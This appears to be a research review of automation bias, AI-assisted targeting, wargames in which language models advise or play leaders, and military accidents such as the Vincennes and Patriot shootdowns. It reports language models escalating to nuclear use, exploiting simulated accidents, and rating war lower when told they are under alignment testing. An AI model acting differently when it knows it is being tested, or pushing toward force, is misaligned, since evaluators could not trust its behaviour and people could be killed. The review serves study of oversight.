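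Following only 8 percent of wrong advice would mean catching 92 percent of the machine's errors, but a real target reviewer would probably catch fewer. The cadets answered one clear question at a time and could see the features that determined the answer, while a reviewer with an outdated database record may see nothing wrong. The AI in the experiment was also wrong half the time. If the older civilian findings apply, cadets would check less carefully after months with a system that was right 95 percent of the time.

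The experiment also did not test for errors of omission, as the researchers note. Participants always answered before the machine did, so they could not overlook an aircraft because the machine had failed to flag it.

### When people can check the evidence

Participants deferred to the AI much more in a simulated drone task. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested 135 students over 12 rounds each. In every round, the students saw eight gray images for 0.65 seconds each, four with an enemy symbol and four with a symbol for civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the student had to remember whether it had been marked as an enemy or a civilian ally.

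A humanoid robot, either physically present or projected on a screen, then agreed or disagreed at random. It had introduced itself as fallible and told the students that the decision was theirs. The students answered again and chose whether to fire a missile. No one told them during the task whether they had been right.

When the robot disagreed, the students reversed their identification 58.3 percent of the time. Their accuracy fell from 72.1 percent to 53.8 percent, only slightly better than guessing. These figures imply that they reversed about 53 percent of their correct answers and about 72 percent of their wrong ones. They had some sense of when they were mistaken, but they still lost more correct answers than they gained because most of their initial answers had been correct.

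Initial confidence averaged 66 out of 100 among students who held out against the robot and 49 among those who gave in. Students who thought the robot more intelligent were also more likely to give in. Whether it stood in the room or appeared on a screen made no difference. Holbrook and colleagues stress that they did not try to copy real targeting procedures, and a talking robot is an unusual adviser, but the lack of feedback is realistic.

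Once the images had passed, the students had only their memory and the robot to rely on. The cadets had seen features that identified the aircraft and had a guide to compare them with. This difference may explain more of the gap than military training does, although the adviser, the participants and the difficulty of the task also differed.

Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested trainees who could watch the scene for themselves. For *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, they showed video clips to 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy in August and September 2024. Each trainee acted as the gunner of a remote weapon protecting a reconnaissance team. In each of the 12 clips, which lasted about 20 seconds, a stranger appeared, sometimes carrying a rifle or other gun and sometimes only a camera or phone. The trainee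 could fire by clicking a mouse, but the orders allowed this only after the trainee had positively identified hostile intent.

Some clips had no labels, while others had correct or incorrect boxes and captions that imitated object-recognition software. Neither the correct nor the incorrect labels made a statistically significant difference to whether the trainees made the right decision.

The trainees made many mistakes that accurate labels could have prevented, so ignoring the machine was not safe. In the first set of clips, they did far worse when the stranger held a camera than a rifle. Dobos and colleagues report model estimates instead of percentages. If the model is an ordinary logistic regression, as its layout suggests, then in the higher-resolution clips the trainees decided correctly about 93 percent of the time for a rifle but only about 29 percent for a camera, which means they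 shot most of the people carrying cameras.

The experimenters had warned the trainees that labels could be wrong, and some trainees may have decided to disregard every label. The sample was also so small that the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. In one set of clips, the estimated benefit of correct labels was 0.44 with a standard error of 0.39, which is compatible with a substantial benefit or a slight harm.

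People in a targeting process differ in how much of the evidence they can see. An analyst who can open the latest image of a building is more like the cadets or the Australian trainees. A commander who hears a two-minute summary is more like the students, and has to rely on someone else's account of evidence that is no longer on the screen. If the pattern holds outside the laboratory, the commander is less likely than the analyst to catch factual errors, despite having more authority to stop the strike.

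### Approving strikes in an Israeli experiment

Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky ran a much larger military study, published as *Black Box Warfare* in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July 2026. They rebuilt the interface and functions of a real AI targeting aid and tested its effect on 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments. Participants considered possible strikes using information from the AI system or human intelligence officers.

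Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from people rather than a machine, according to Shereshevsky, and the difference was largest when the strike would cause a lot of harm to civilians. More detailed information removed the difference. A commenter on Schneier's blog post *AI for Military Support* (2026), which reproduces the paper's abstract, describes this detail as three pieces of source data for each strike. The commenter also says that men, political conservatives and people who felt more vengeful toward the enemy approved more strikes.

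The researchers conclude that their participants showed algorithm aversion and no automation bias. This is good evidence against the assumption that soldiers automatically defer to software. However, the abstract and Shereshevsky's summary give only the direction of the effect, not its size. On a list of 1,000 targets, a gap of two percentage points would mean 20 fewer approvals, and a gap of 20 points would mean 200 fewer.

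A deeper problem with the measure is that willingness to approve a strike is different from the ability to recognize a wrong target. Suppose two groups of reviewers each receive 100 proposals from an AI system, 10 of them wrong. The first group approves 70, including 9 wrong ones, and the second approves 80, including 2 wrong ones. The first group looks more skeptical of the AI, but about 13 percent of the targets it approves are wrong, compared with 2.5 percent for the second.

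To detect this difference, researchers have to include some wrong proposals and give participants a way to discover that they are wrong. Neither the abstract nor Shereshevsky's account mentions such proposals. As described there, the experiments compare trust in two sources. A soldier can trust an intelligence officer more than the machine and still trust the machine too much. Or the officer may be more reliable than the machine, in which case preferring the officer's advice is not algorithm aversion.

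The extra caution about civilian harm is still encouraging, because mistakes there do the most damage. It suggests that soldiers do not think a machine's recommendation settles the moral question. But a survey participant has no queue of targets and no commander asking for more. Press reports of 20-second approvals in Gaza describe work under very different pressure. Shereshevsky describes the experiment as a single study with clear limitations and calls for research on the conditions that increase or reduce reliance on AI.

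### Explanations

In the Israeli experiment, more source data made the AI system as persuasive as the human officers. This could be because participants approved more of the machine's proposals or fewer of the officers'. The abstract also reports "more thoughtful evaluations" of the AI's advice. More thought should help, but if explanations increase approval of right and wrong proposals equally, soldiers will approve more wrong targets.

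Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the best designs for reducing automation bias make people question the machine's output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or take too much effort to follow can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

A target reviewer who sees the message "three indicators match" mostly has to trust it. A reviewer who gets a link to the underlying image, with its date, could notice that the image is two years old. An experiment could compare the two formats by including some outdated images and counting how many reviewers notice. The Israeli researchers' replica would be well suited to this.

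### Answering before the machine does

Asking reviewers to record their own judgment before they see the machine's answer is a popular proposal for keeping them independent. The West Point and drone experiments both did this, but only to measure how often people changed their minds. Neither included a group that saw the machine's answer first, so neither shows how much the procedure helps. The drone experiment shows that the procedure can fail, since most students abandoned a recorded answer when the robot contradicted it.

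Long familiarity with an adviser may not solve the problem. *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), by Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, describes 62 US military cadets who spent three months working with either a robot or a human adviser in a command-and-control exercise. Afterward the cadets faced a hypothetical war and had to divide millions of deaths between soldiers and civilians, with five options ranging from sacrificing all the soldiers to sacrificing all the civilians. Sacrificing the civilians produced the fewest deaths overall.

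After the cadets made their first choice, the adviser recommended minimizing total deaths, and 30 of the 62 changed their answer. The robot and the human had about the same influence, with 20 of 41 cadets changing their answer after the robot's advice and 10 of 21 after the human's. The cadets then received the opposite recommendation, to protect civilians. Of the 30 who had changed their answer, 28 changed it again, 16 of them back to their first choice.

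No group answered a second time without advice, so some cadets may have changed their minds only because the researchers asked again. The dilemma also has no agreed correct answer, so the experiment measures how much the advice influenced cadets, not whether they chose wrongly. Still, it is worrying that so many cadets followed whichever recommendation came last. If officers in a headquarters do the same, the order of the briefings could affect the decision.

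Tossell and colleagues recommend presenting competing values at the same time. A target folder could similarly show the best evidence against a target beside the evidence for it. Their experiment presented the two recommendations one after the other, so it does not show that a side-by-side display would work better.

### Training and warnings

The West Point results are the most hopeful sign that training could work, but they cannot establish that it does, because people were not randomly assigned to attend West Point. CSET's case studies also suggest that training helps, but they cannot show how many errors a particular course would prevent.

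The Australian result suggests a danger in training people simply by telling them that the machine makes mistakes. A general warning doesn't help them tell good advice from bad, so they may discount all of it. Telling them where the machine fails would be more useful, for example that it often confuses cameras with rifles at long range. Researchers could test this by giving some trainees the general warning, some the specific one and some no warning, and then having the software fail mostly in the specified conditions. Useful training would lead people to reject more wrong labels without rejecting more correct ones.

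### Letting the machine check the person

A more radical remedy is to reverse the roles, so that a person acts and the AI does the checking. *Who is controlling whom?* discusses this alternative. The paper reports experiments on security decisions that cast doubt on whether people can control an AI system whose behavior is hard to predict. It also warns that a person who formally keeps the decision may take the moral blame for the machine's mistakes.

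In targeting, an analyst would choose a building and the software would show a warning if the latest image was old or a school stood next door. The analyst would have to form a judgment before seeing the software's output, and the number of targets would stay within what people can produce. An army that bought the software to strike more targets would lose most of that benefit. People might also start taking the absence of a warning as proof that a target is safe, which is the error of omission that the West Point experiment could not measure.

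### Switching the machine off

A force that loses confidence in an aid can also go back to manual work, but the aid may still influence people's decisions after it is gone. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* describes experiments in which people classified images with help from a biased AI system and then continued without it. In the third experiment, participants' errors did not decrease after the researchers removed the AI. They also extended its bias to images that were evenly balanced between the two categories.

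The participants were civilians doing an artificial task, and experienced analysts may recover faster. But an army that switches off faulty targeting software cannot assume its analysts will immediately judge as they did before they used it. It could test them on the kinds of cases the software got wrong, and have someone who never used the software review the same cases.

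## Wargames on automation and escalation

Researchers use wargames to study whether software makes war more likely, because they can't stage a real crisis between two nuclear powers. Players take the roles of leaders or commanders, make decisions in an invented crisis and then face the other side's response. In *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate* (2026), Panda and Reddie argue that these games are mainly useful for learning how and why players make their decisions, which the players explain in a discussion afterward. A game can also reveal a path to war that planners had dismissed. The US game Proud Prophet ended in a simulated nuclear exchange in 1983. According to the European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025), the game helped turn US policy away from the idea that leaders could control nuclear escalation.

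Games are much worse at showing how often something would happen. If one of ten teams starts a war, the true rate among similar teams could be anywhere from under 1 percent to about 45 percent. The players also know that nobody will die. League and Dawson, two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, write in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026) that games give players a strong and unrealistic bias toward action.

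Automation could cause unwanted escalation in at least three ways. Machines could act before leaders have time to signal restraint, software that advises leaders could be biased toward force, or each side could misjudge whether a person or a machine was behind the other's action. Requiring human approval would slow the machines down, but it would help less if the person relied on biased advice, and a rival usually couldn't see that a person had approved the action.

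### Acting before leaders can signal

Researchers at RAND, a US research organization, ran a wargame for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) in which players commanded autonomous systems and chose how much freedom to give them. The speed of these systems led to escalation that the players had not intended, though a single exploratory game cannot show how likely this is. RAND also expects machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals of de-escalation. If a captain turned a ship away to show restraint, for example, software that tracked only the ship's distance might miss the gesture.

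Human approval on one side may not give the other side more time to decide how to respond. *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, a journalist's account of military AI and a recent wargame, includes a hypothetical example from Stephen Herzog, who studies nuclear weapons. The United States tries to hit a Chinese target with a conventional missile from far away, but the launch fails. Battle management software then reassigns the target to a submarine just off the Chinese coast, which leaves China seconds instead of minutes to decide whether the attack is nuclear. An American officer could approve the change as a routine substitution without noticing that it gives China less time.

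Another RAND experiment, *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues, 2020), varied automation more directly by adapting a commercial board game to include both remotely operated and fully autonomous combat vehicles. But the game covered battles between companies of soldiers, so it concerned how well the vehicles fought, not whether a crisis would grow into a war.

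### Choosing a human in the loop

*Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, reports on a wargame from Stanford's Hoover Institution in which players decided how much to supervise an AI weapon. The 214 players had academic, intelligence, military or government backgrounds and worked in 48 teams. Each team advised the US president in a fictional crisis near Taiwan, where an American carrier group faced many small vessels of China's maritime militia, and recommended rules for the new weapon. The researchers varied the weapon's accuracy (high or low) and the amount of training its crew had received (much or little).

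Neither difference had a statistically significant effect on the teams' choices. The West Point cadets, by contrast, paid attention to how thoroughly developers had tested an AI adviser. However, with about 24 teams on each side of a comparison, an effect of 20 percentage points could easily have failed to reach significance.

In the second half, the president used the weapon whatever the team had recommended, and it misfired, causing casualties among the Chinese militia. China then either escalated or tried to preserve the status quo, and its response did affect the teams' choices. About 65 percent of the teams that had acted to de-escalate in the first half took aggressive actions in the second, compared with 94 percent of those that had begun aggressively.

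The journalist played a later version as an adviser to China's president. The AI system in the game could coordinate the defenses of a whole naval force and had reached 95 percent accuracy in tests. Every group kept a human in the loop, however dangerous the crisis became, but the script had the system fire on an American ship anyway.

These games therefore cannot show whether human approval prevents misfires, but they do show that people who know the subject want to keep it, even under pressure. They also show that cautious rules do not guarantee a cautious response once people have died.

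### Language models as crisis advisers

Computer models were linked to escalation in wargames long before ChatGPT. Lamparth and colleagues cite early US military efforts to replace human players with them, which made play more "rational" but also led to more use of nuclear weapons.

In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five language models play the leaders of eight countries over 14 simulated days. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, sometimes to nuclear weapons. According to the researchers' policy brief for Stanford's AI research institute, HAI, the worst escalation came from the only model without training on human feedback, which rewards answers people prefer.

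Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with human experts in the same Taiwan game, asking each model to simulate whole teams. Of the 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 chose 16 about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for the newer GPT-4o. All three models could choose escalatory options, but in the first half of the game they were also more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon. GPT-3.5 became more likely to fire at Chinese vessels when the briefing included the president's priorities, even though one of them was to avoid escalation.

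The simulated advisers also rarely disagreed. Describing all of them as strict pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change the team's decisions. A staff officer who asked such a model for both a cautious and a bold view might have received much the same advice.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash in 21 simulated nuclear crises. Each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the rival's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, with options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. In 95 percent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. In 76 percent, the crisis escalated to threats of much larger strategic strikes. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

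Payne's percentages imply that GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in one of its six appearances in scenarios without a deadline and in all eight with one. The deadlines limited the number of turns but did not force the models to think faster, so this result is not evidence about machine speed. It does suggest that a phrase like "we must settle this by Friday" could change a model's advice. But Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, whose other features may also have contributed.

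All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 had chosen a slightly less extreme action, and a rule that simulated accidents turned it into all-out war.

An aggressive AI adviser causes escalation only if leaders follow its advice. Suppose a model recommended a strike in 40 of 100 crises in which leaders would otherwise have held back. Leaders who followed that advice a tenth of the time would launch four extra strikes, and leaders who followed it half the time would launch 20. Games in which models play each other measure only how often the models recommend or choose force, not how often leaders would follow their advice.

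The experiments on soldiers suggest that people follow advice more readily when they cannot check it, and a leader cannot look up what a rival will do next. Common Dreams' *AI Opted to Use Nuclear Weapons 95% of the Time* quotes the security scholar Tong Zhao, who expects very short timelines to give military planners stronger reasons to rely on AI. Speed and slanted advice could then reinforce each other.

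Researchers have come close to testing this combination. The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) describes a December 2023 exercise in which a human and an AI version of the US National Security Council worked separately on the same Taiwan crisis. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) asked experts to consider how an AI adviser would affect a Chinese blockade of Taiwan. A better test would give some human teams a model's advice and others none, then compare their decisions.

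Outside the games, AI also played a part in the planned boarding of a Chinese ship. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) describes the episode as a near-war.

### Why the models escalate

Payne attributes much of the behavior to the models themselves, while Panda and Reddie point to the text the models learned from. The classic works on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and governments publicly exaggerate how willing they are to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on it. Officials discuss their doubts in private, so those doubts do not become training data.

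League and Dawson suspect that the design of the games affects whether AI players use nuclear weapons. They had AI players act out a border dispute between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue. The players avoided war, and did so again after Red received new tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson then gave Red an explicit objective, to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons. They ran each version only a few times. Their players also wrote their own moves, while Payne's chose from a list, so League and Dawson do not know which difference between their games and Payne's mattered.

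Payne's rules partly support their suspicion. In each turn, the side that chose the more escalatory action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Fighting also wore down both sides' forces, but restraint usually lost against an aggressive rival. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models when there was no deadline. A model that escalated may therefore have been playing the game well.

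A related criticism is that the scenarios' resemblance to the Cold War primed the models to behave as they did. Payne replies that each model played both sides, and that the three behaved very differently with the same background. This is a good argument that the Cold War setting did not determine the results. But the scoring rules, which were the same for all three models, could still have made all of them more aggressive.

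Others object that the crises were unrealistic. Semafor's *AI chatbots show hawkish tendencies in war simulations* (2026) notes that they often involved the threat of a first strike or annihilation, and that Payne did not use the companies' top models. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that no government is likely to let machines decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Payne agrees that nobody proposes this, but expects AI to help choose targets and assess escalation, where a tendency toward force would still matter.

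Panda and Reddie call it a "category error" to treat games between AI models as wargames, because they provide no evidence of how people would behave. League and Dawson respond that leaders will increasingly make decisions with AI's help, so AI's part in those decisions is worth studying too. Both positions are compatible with using these games to test an AI adviser, but neither supports using them to predict what a president would do.

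The objection that nothing real is at stake also applies differently to models, because a human player always knows whether they are in a game or a war, while a model has to infer this from the text it receives. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) shows how much that text can matter. Chupilkin asked 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The 32 versions of the scenario varied the chance of success, public support, civilian and military casualties, and economic cost.

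The average answer was 20.7, but it fell to 7.3 when Chupilkin added one sentence telling the models that this was a test of their alignment with human values. Every model became less willing. The chance of success had been the most important factor for 17 of the 20 models, but civilian casualties became the most important for 12. This was mainly because the models gave less weight to success and public support. The weight they gave to civilians did not clearly increase overall. An armed force that announced its safety test in the prompt could therefore approve an adviser that behaved differently in use.

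The models also appear less warlike in these answers than in Payne's games, but the tasks were different. Chupilkin asked whether to start a war, while Payne's models were already in a crisis they could lose. A model that is reluctant to start a war could still give dangerous advice to the side that is losing one.

Prompts can also make a model less aggressive. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated part of Rivera's game with a small model, Mistral-7B. Asking the model to consider ways to de-escalate before it acted cut the average escalation score by 57 percent. Reducing the randomness of its answers cut the score by 48 percent. Without these changes, the eight simulated countries took about six nuclear actions in ten games. With the de-escalation prompt, they took none.

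Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models are premature. Their result shows that users can influence a model, but an officer looking for aggressive options could presumably steer it toward them. They also tested only one model in one scenario and did not measure whether the countries achieved their other goals. The better safeguard may be to ask the same question with several prompts and show the leader how much the advice changes.

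### Who, or what, fired?

A rival can see a missile launch without knowing whether an officer ordered it. In the Hoover game, China could have mistaken the misfire for a deliberate American attack. The designers varied China's response but not its beliefs, so the game does not isolate the effect of that misunderstanding.

*Algorithms and Influence* (Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg, 2022) used a survey experiment to examine how AI affects decisions in a crisis. According to a Cato Institute summary of a talk by Lin-Greenberg, the use of AI by either friendly or rival forces significantly affected the decisions of US national security practitioners, but the summary does not give the direction of the effect. People might forgive a machine's mistake more easily than an officer's, or they might punish a rival for trusting the machine.

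Forces may also change how autonomous their systems are to show resolve, as players did in RAND's game. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that AI could make nuclear threats more effective, and Payne cites their earlier experiments suggesting that automated threats can be more credible because people have less control over them. In 1962, for example, President Kennedy could in theory have announced that machines would fire on any Soviet ship that crossed the blockade of Cuba. The threat would have been hard to dismiss, but nobody could then have spared a ship that crossed by mistake. A force that wants to show resolve may therefore have a reason to reduce human control, even though that control makes accidents less likely.

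In Payne's simulations, a nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 percent chance of accidentally becoming more extreme than the model had chosen. Only the side that took the action knew about the accident, because the rival saw only the result. Accidents occurred in 86 percent of the games. Some models tried to take advantage of their own accidents, for instance by reasoning that the rival would now think them more willing to take risks. The simulations show how an accident can look like a deliberate threat, but they don't show whether people would react differently if they knew that a machine had caused it.

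After the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line between their leaders. Such a line could help after an AI accident if the caller knew what had happened and the other side believed the explanation. The caller's force would therefore need records from which it could quickly tell whether a person or the software had chosen the target.

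## Accident investigations from the Vincennes to the McCain

Investigators of some accidents have had records of what the machine displayed and how people responded. Unlike players in a wargame, those people knew that lives were at stake. Three such accidents, spanning almost 30 years, involved a warship's combat system, an air defense battery and a ship's steering controls.

### USS Vincennes, 1988

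The cruiser *Vincennes* carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks ships and aircraft by radar and can automate every step up to firing a missile. On July 3, 1988, Aegis supplied each aircraft's position, speed and altitude, but sailors judged what each aircraft was, and the captain, Will Rogers, decided whether to shoot.

The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai, 27 minutes late, from an airfield used by both airliners and the Iranian military. Rear Admiral William Fogarty used the ship's data tapes to reconstruct the next seven minutes for the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). A sailor aimed a device that reads aircraft identification codes at the airfield and left it pointed there for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on.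 The device picked up a military code, probably from another aircraft still on the ground, that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. From then on, the ship's air defense team believed an F-14 was approaching.

Aegis tracked the airliner correctly the whole time. The airliner was climbing through about 12,000 feet when a petty officer began calling out that it was descending, although the petty officer's own screen showed it climbing. Rogers's air warfare adviser passed the reports on without checking the readout on his console. Rogers decided to fire some 20 to 30 seconds after the first report. Two missiles hit the airliner, and all 290 people on board died. One supervisor firmly remembered seeing the airliner at 7,800 feet, but it did not fall to that altitude until 33 seconds after the first missile hit.

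To explain the false reports, Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people who are sure of a story unconsciously distort evidence that contradicts it. Fogarty also thought the petty officer might have confused altitude with range, which was decreasing. The large screens that Rogers and his senior officers used could not show live altitude, so the officers could not use them to check the reports.

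*Machine Failing* describes a later reconstruction in which Aegis played a larger part. In it, the system automatically changed the airliner's track number from 4474 to 4131, then gave 4474 to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier. Anyone who then looked up 4474 would have received correct data about the wrong aircraft. Fogarty had ruled out a mix-up because no two aircraft shared the number 4131, but that does not establish what happened to 4474. If the reconstruction is right, some of the crew may have relied on the system's data rather than ignored it.

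Several people could have caught the mistake, but they did not check it independently. Three other sailors supported the report of a descent, but investigators could not tell whether they had reached that conclusion separately. Rogers also asked the admiral commanding the task force for permission to engage. The admiral agreed on condition that the ship warn the aircraft first, but he had no usable live data link and relied on the ship's identification.

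Fogarty found that no one in the Navy had been negligent and that Aegis had worked as designed. He added that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data. Fogarty's superiors disagreed about how much the altitude reports mattered. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the last report might have been pivotal and gave the adviser a letter of censure. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it had determined the decision to fire and recommended withdrawing the letter, which the Secretary of Defense did.

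The recommendations concerned displays and training more than authority. Fogarty wanted an option to show altitude on the large screens, an identification device that followed the selected aircraft, and missile exercises in which some of the incoming drones behaved like airliners. He recommended no change to the rules of engagement. He and Crist also called for research on stress in ships like the *Vincennes*.

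That research became Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), a Navy program that ran through most of the 1990s. Its researchers studied how teams in a ship's combat information center make decisions with little time and ambiguous data. They developed training in which crews practiced sharing information, questioning their first explanation and reviewing their mistakes. They also built a prototype display that showed an aircraft's recent movements and listed evidence for and against treating it as a threat. Flight 655's steady climb would have appeared on such a display as evidence against an attack. But the researchers tested these ideas mainly in simulated engagements, so their results do not show how many mistaken attacks the program prevented at sea.

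### Patriot batteries in Iraq, 2003

The Army's Patriot air defense system has a semi-automatic mode, with a human in the loop, and an automatic mode, with a human on the loop. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a system the United States built to shoot down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Almost nothing else was likely to be flying there, whereas Patriot worked in airspace full of friendly aircraft. Hawley, an Army Research Laboratory psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, describes automatic mode as mostly all-or-nothing, with few points at which an operator could influence a decision.

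In the first accident, in the early hours of March 23, 2003, local time, a Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado descending toward its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot system classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The crew saw the symbol for such a missile heading straight at them and had about a minute to decide. They queried the aircraft's identification system, received no answer and fired in self-defense.

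The British investigators listed failures on both sides. The Tornado's identification system had a fault, probably a loss of power that the cockpit did not indicate. Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered weapons from all over the world, not just those Iraq was likely to have. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second identification method. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace. The Army had trained the crew to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. If they had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the jet as its path changed.

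Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and destroyed it with a missile, but no one died.

A precaution contributed to the third accident. Hawley writes that after the loss of the Tornado, commanders had batteries keep their launchers on standby so that someone could take a second look before a shot. The batteries stayed in automatic mode. About a week later, radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare. But a battery in automatic mode with a ready launcher fires at any target it has classified as hostile, so the order led to a launch. While searching for the nonexistent missile, the interceptor homed in on a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet and killed the pilot.

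The crew that shot down the Tornado accepted a wrong classification and chose to fire, but the officer in the Hornet case never knowingly approved a shot. The control meant to give people a second look also worked as a trigger. An Army board recommended a reprimand for failing to abort the missile in flight. Hawley considers that hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do.

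The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Secretary of Defense, reviewed Patriot's performance in the whole campaign. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none caused damage or deaths. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same airspace, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. Even a system that misclassified only 1 friendly sortie in 10,000 (a hypothetical rate) would have mistaken about four aircraft for missiles, so almost a third of the 13 objects it classified as missiles would have been friendly aircraft.

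The board blamed an identification system that had performed poorly in many exercises, weak links between Patriot and other air defenses, and a largely automatic way of operating that suited heavy missile attacks better than this war. It recommended more operator involvement and control, along with new software, displays and training.

Hawley is less confident about operators. He argues that people are poor at watching an automated system for long periods and then taking over at the right moment. A general had asked his laboratory how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answers that a system with a badly trained crew is fully automated in practice, regardless of the rules, and he is no longer sure what adequate training would be. He recommends training operators with difficult cases that teach them when to trust the system,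 rather than with drills that reward following the procedure. He would keep automatic mode, because a large missile attack could overwhelm people trying to approve every shot.

His account has its own bias, because he had warned about these dangers in a 1992 paper and the accidents proved him right. But an Army specialist who investigated the accidents told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened, and the British investigators independently criticized the training.

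The Army kept Patriot, but after the Hornet accident the Air Force took away the batteries' right to fire on their own, even in self-defense. Hawley notes that this effectively removed Patriot from the fight, because a ballistic missile can arrive before a distant headquarters approves a shot. No more missiles came, so the restriction did no harm in that war. Similar limits were still in force when he wrote in 2017.

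The Army also upgraded the software, added oversight of firing decisions and taught operators to question the system's classifications. But it had cut training and crew experience after the 1991 Gulf War, and by 2017 it had not substantially lengthened the courses. Crews still moved on before they became expert. When tests of new software departed from the script, crews still made mistakes like those of 2003.

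### USS John S. McCain, 2017

The destroyer *John S. McCain* had a touchscreen system for steering and controlling its engines. The system gave no advice about targets, and no one fired a weapon. The accident is still relevant to human control because the crew had the means to control the ship but could not use them.

On August 21, 2017, the USS *John S. McCain* was overtaking the tanker *Alnic MC* in the crowded Singapore Strait. About an hour before the collision, its captain had switched the steering system to a backup manual mode. He had grown used to this mode partly because he did not understand some of the automated functions. The crew then moved control of the engines to another station and accidentally moved the steering too. The helmsman believed the ship could no longer steer.

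The crew of the USS John S. McCain could have steered the destroyer right up to its collision with a tanker, according to *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight*, a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent US agency that investigates transport accidents. A sailor trying to slow the ship reduced power on only one side, which made it turn faster toward the tanker, and the rest of the bridge team did not notice. When other sailors took over the steering from the back of the ship, they briefly turned the rudder the wrong way. The collision killed ten American sailors. The Naval Safety Command's *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision* puts the damage at more than $223 million and records that the destroyer did not return to operations until June 2020.

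The NTSB's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC* (2019) identifies the probable cause as the Navy's poor oversight of the ship, which led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures. The NTSB also found that the use of manual steering mode contributed to the collision by removing a safeguard against accidental transfers of steering. Some of the sailors on watch had come from another warship with "significantly different" steering controls, according to Shephard Media's *'Sudden turn' by US warship led to collision*.

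The design also made mistakes more likely. Riviera's *Touchscreens pinpointed as the cause of the collision* quotes the agency's explanation that an operator can feel the position of a mechanical throttle but not of a touchscreen one. Sailors told the Navy's investigators that they regularly turned the touchscreen off to avoid changing the rudder by accident, and that they ignored fault warnings because the displays were hard to read.

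The Navy dismissed the ship's top officers and later surveyed crews across the fleet, who overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls. In August 2019, the Navy announced that it would add physical throttles and simplify the touchscreens. It kept the contractor, Northrop Grumman, and the digital system itself, much as the Army had kept Patriot.

### Why more human control is not a general remedy

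The crew of the *Vincennes* made incorrect reports despite correct radar data, whereas the operators in the Tornado accident accepted a machine's incorrect classification. A rule to follow the machine might have saved Flight 655, but it would not have saved the Tornado. A rule to rely on their own judgment could have led the operators to spare the Tornado's crew, but it would not have helped on the *Vincennes*, where people were already convinced that an F-14 was attacking.

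CSET describes the Army's use of Patriot as biased toward the system and the Navy's use of Aegis as biased toward the human, and it treats Aegis as a case where bias against automation caused harm. This description fits the two organizations better than it fits the people on the *Vincennes*. The adviser there trusted a colleague and did not look at the machine's altitude reading, and nobody seems to have considered the reading and rejected it as unreliable.

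A separate source of evidence could have helped in both cases. The adviser on the *Vincennes* needed only to glance at the readout in front of him, while the Patriot crew needed a working link to other units that could see the Tornado. Telling either crew to exercise more judgment would not have provided either of these. The Defense Science Board's call for more operator control therefore makes sense only as part of its wider package, which included better identification and communications.

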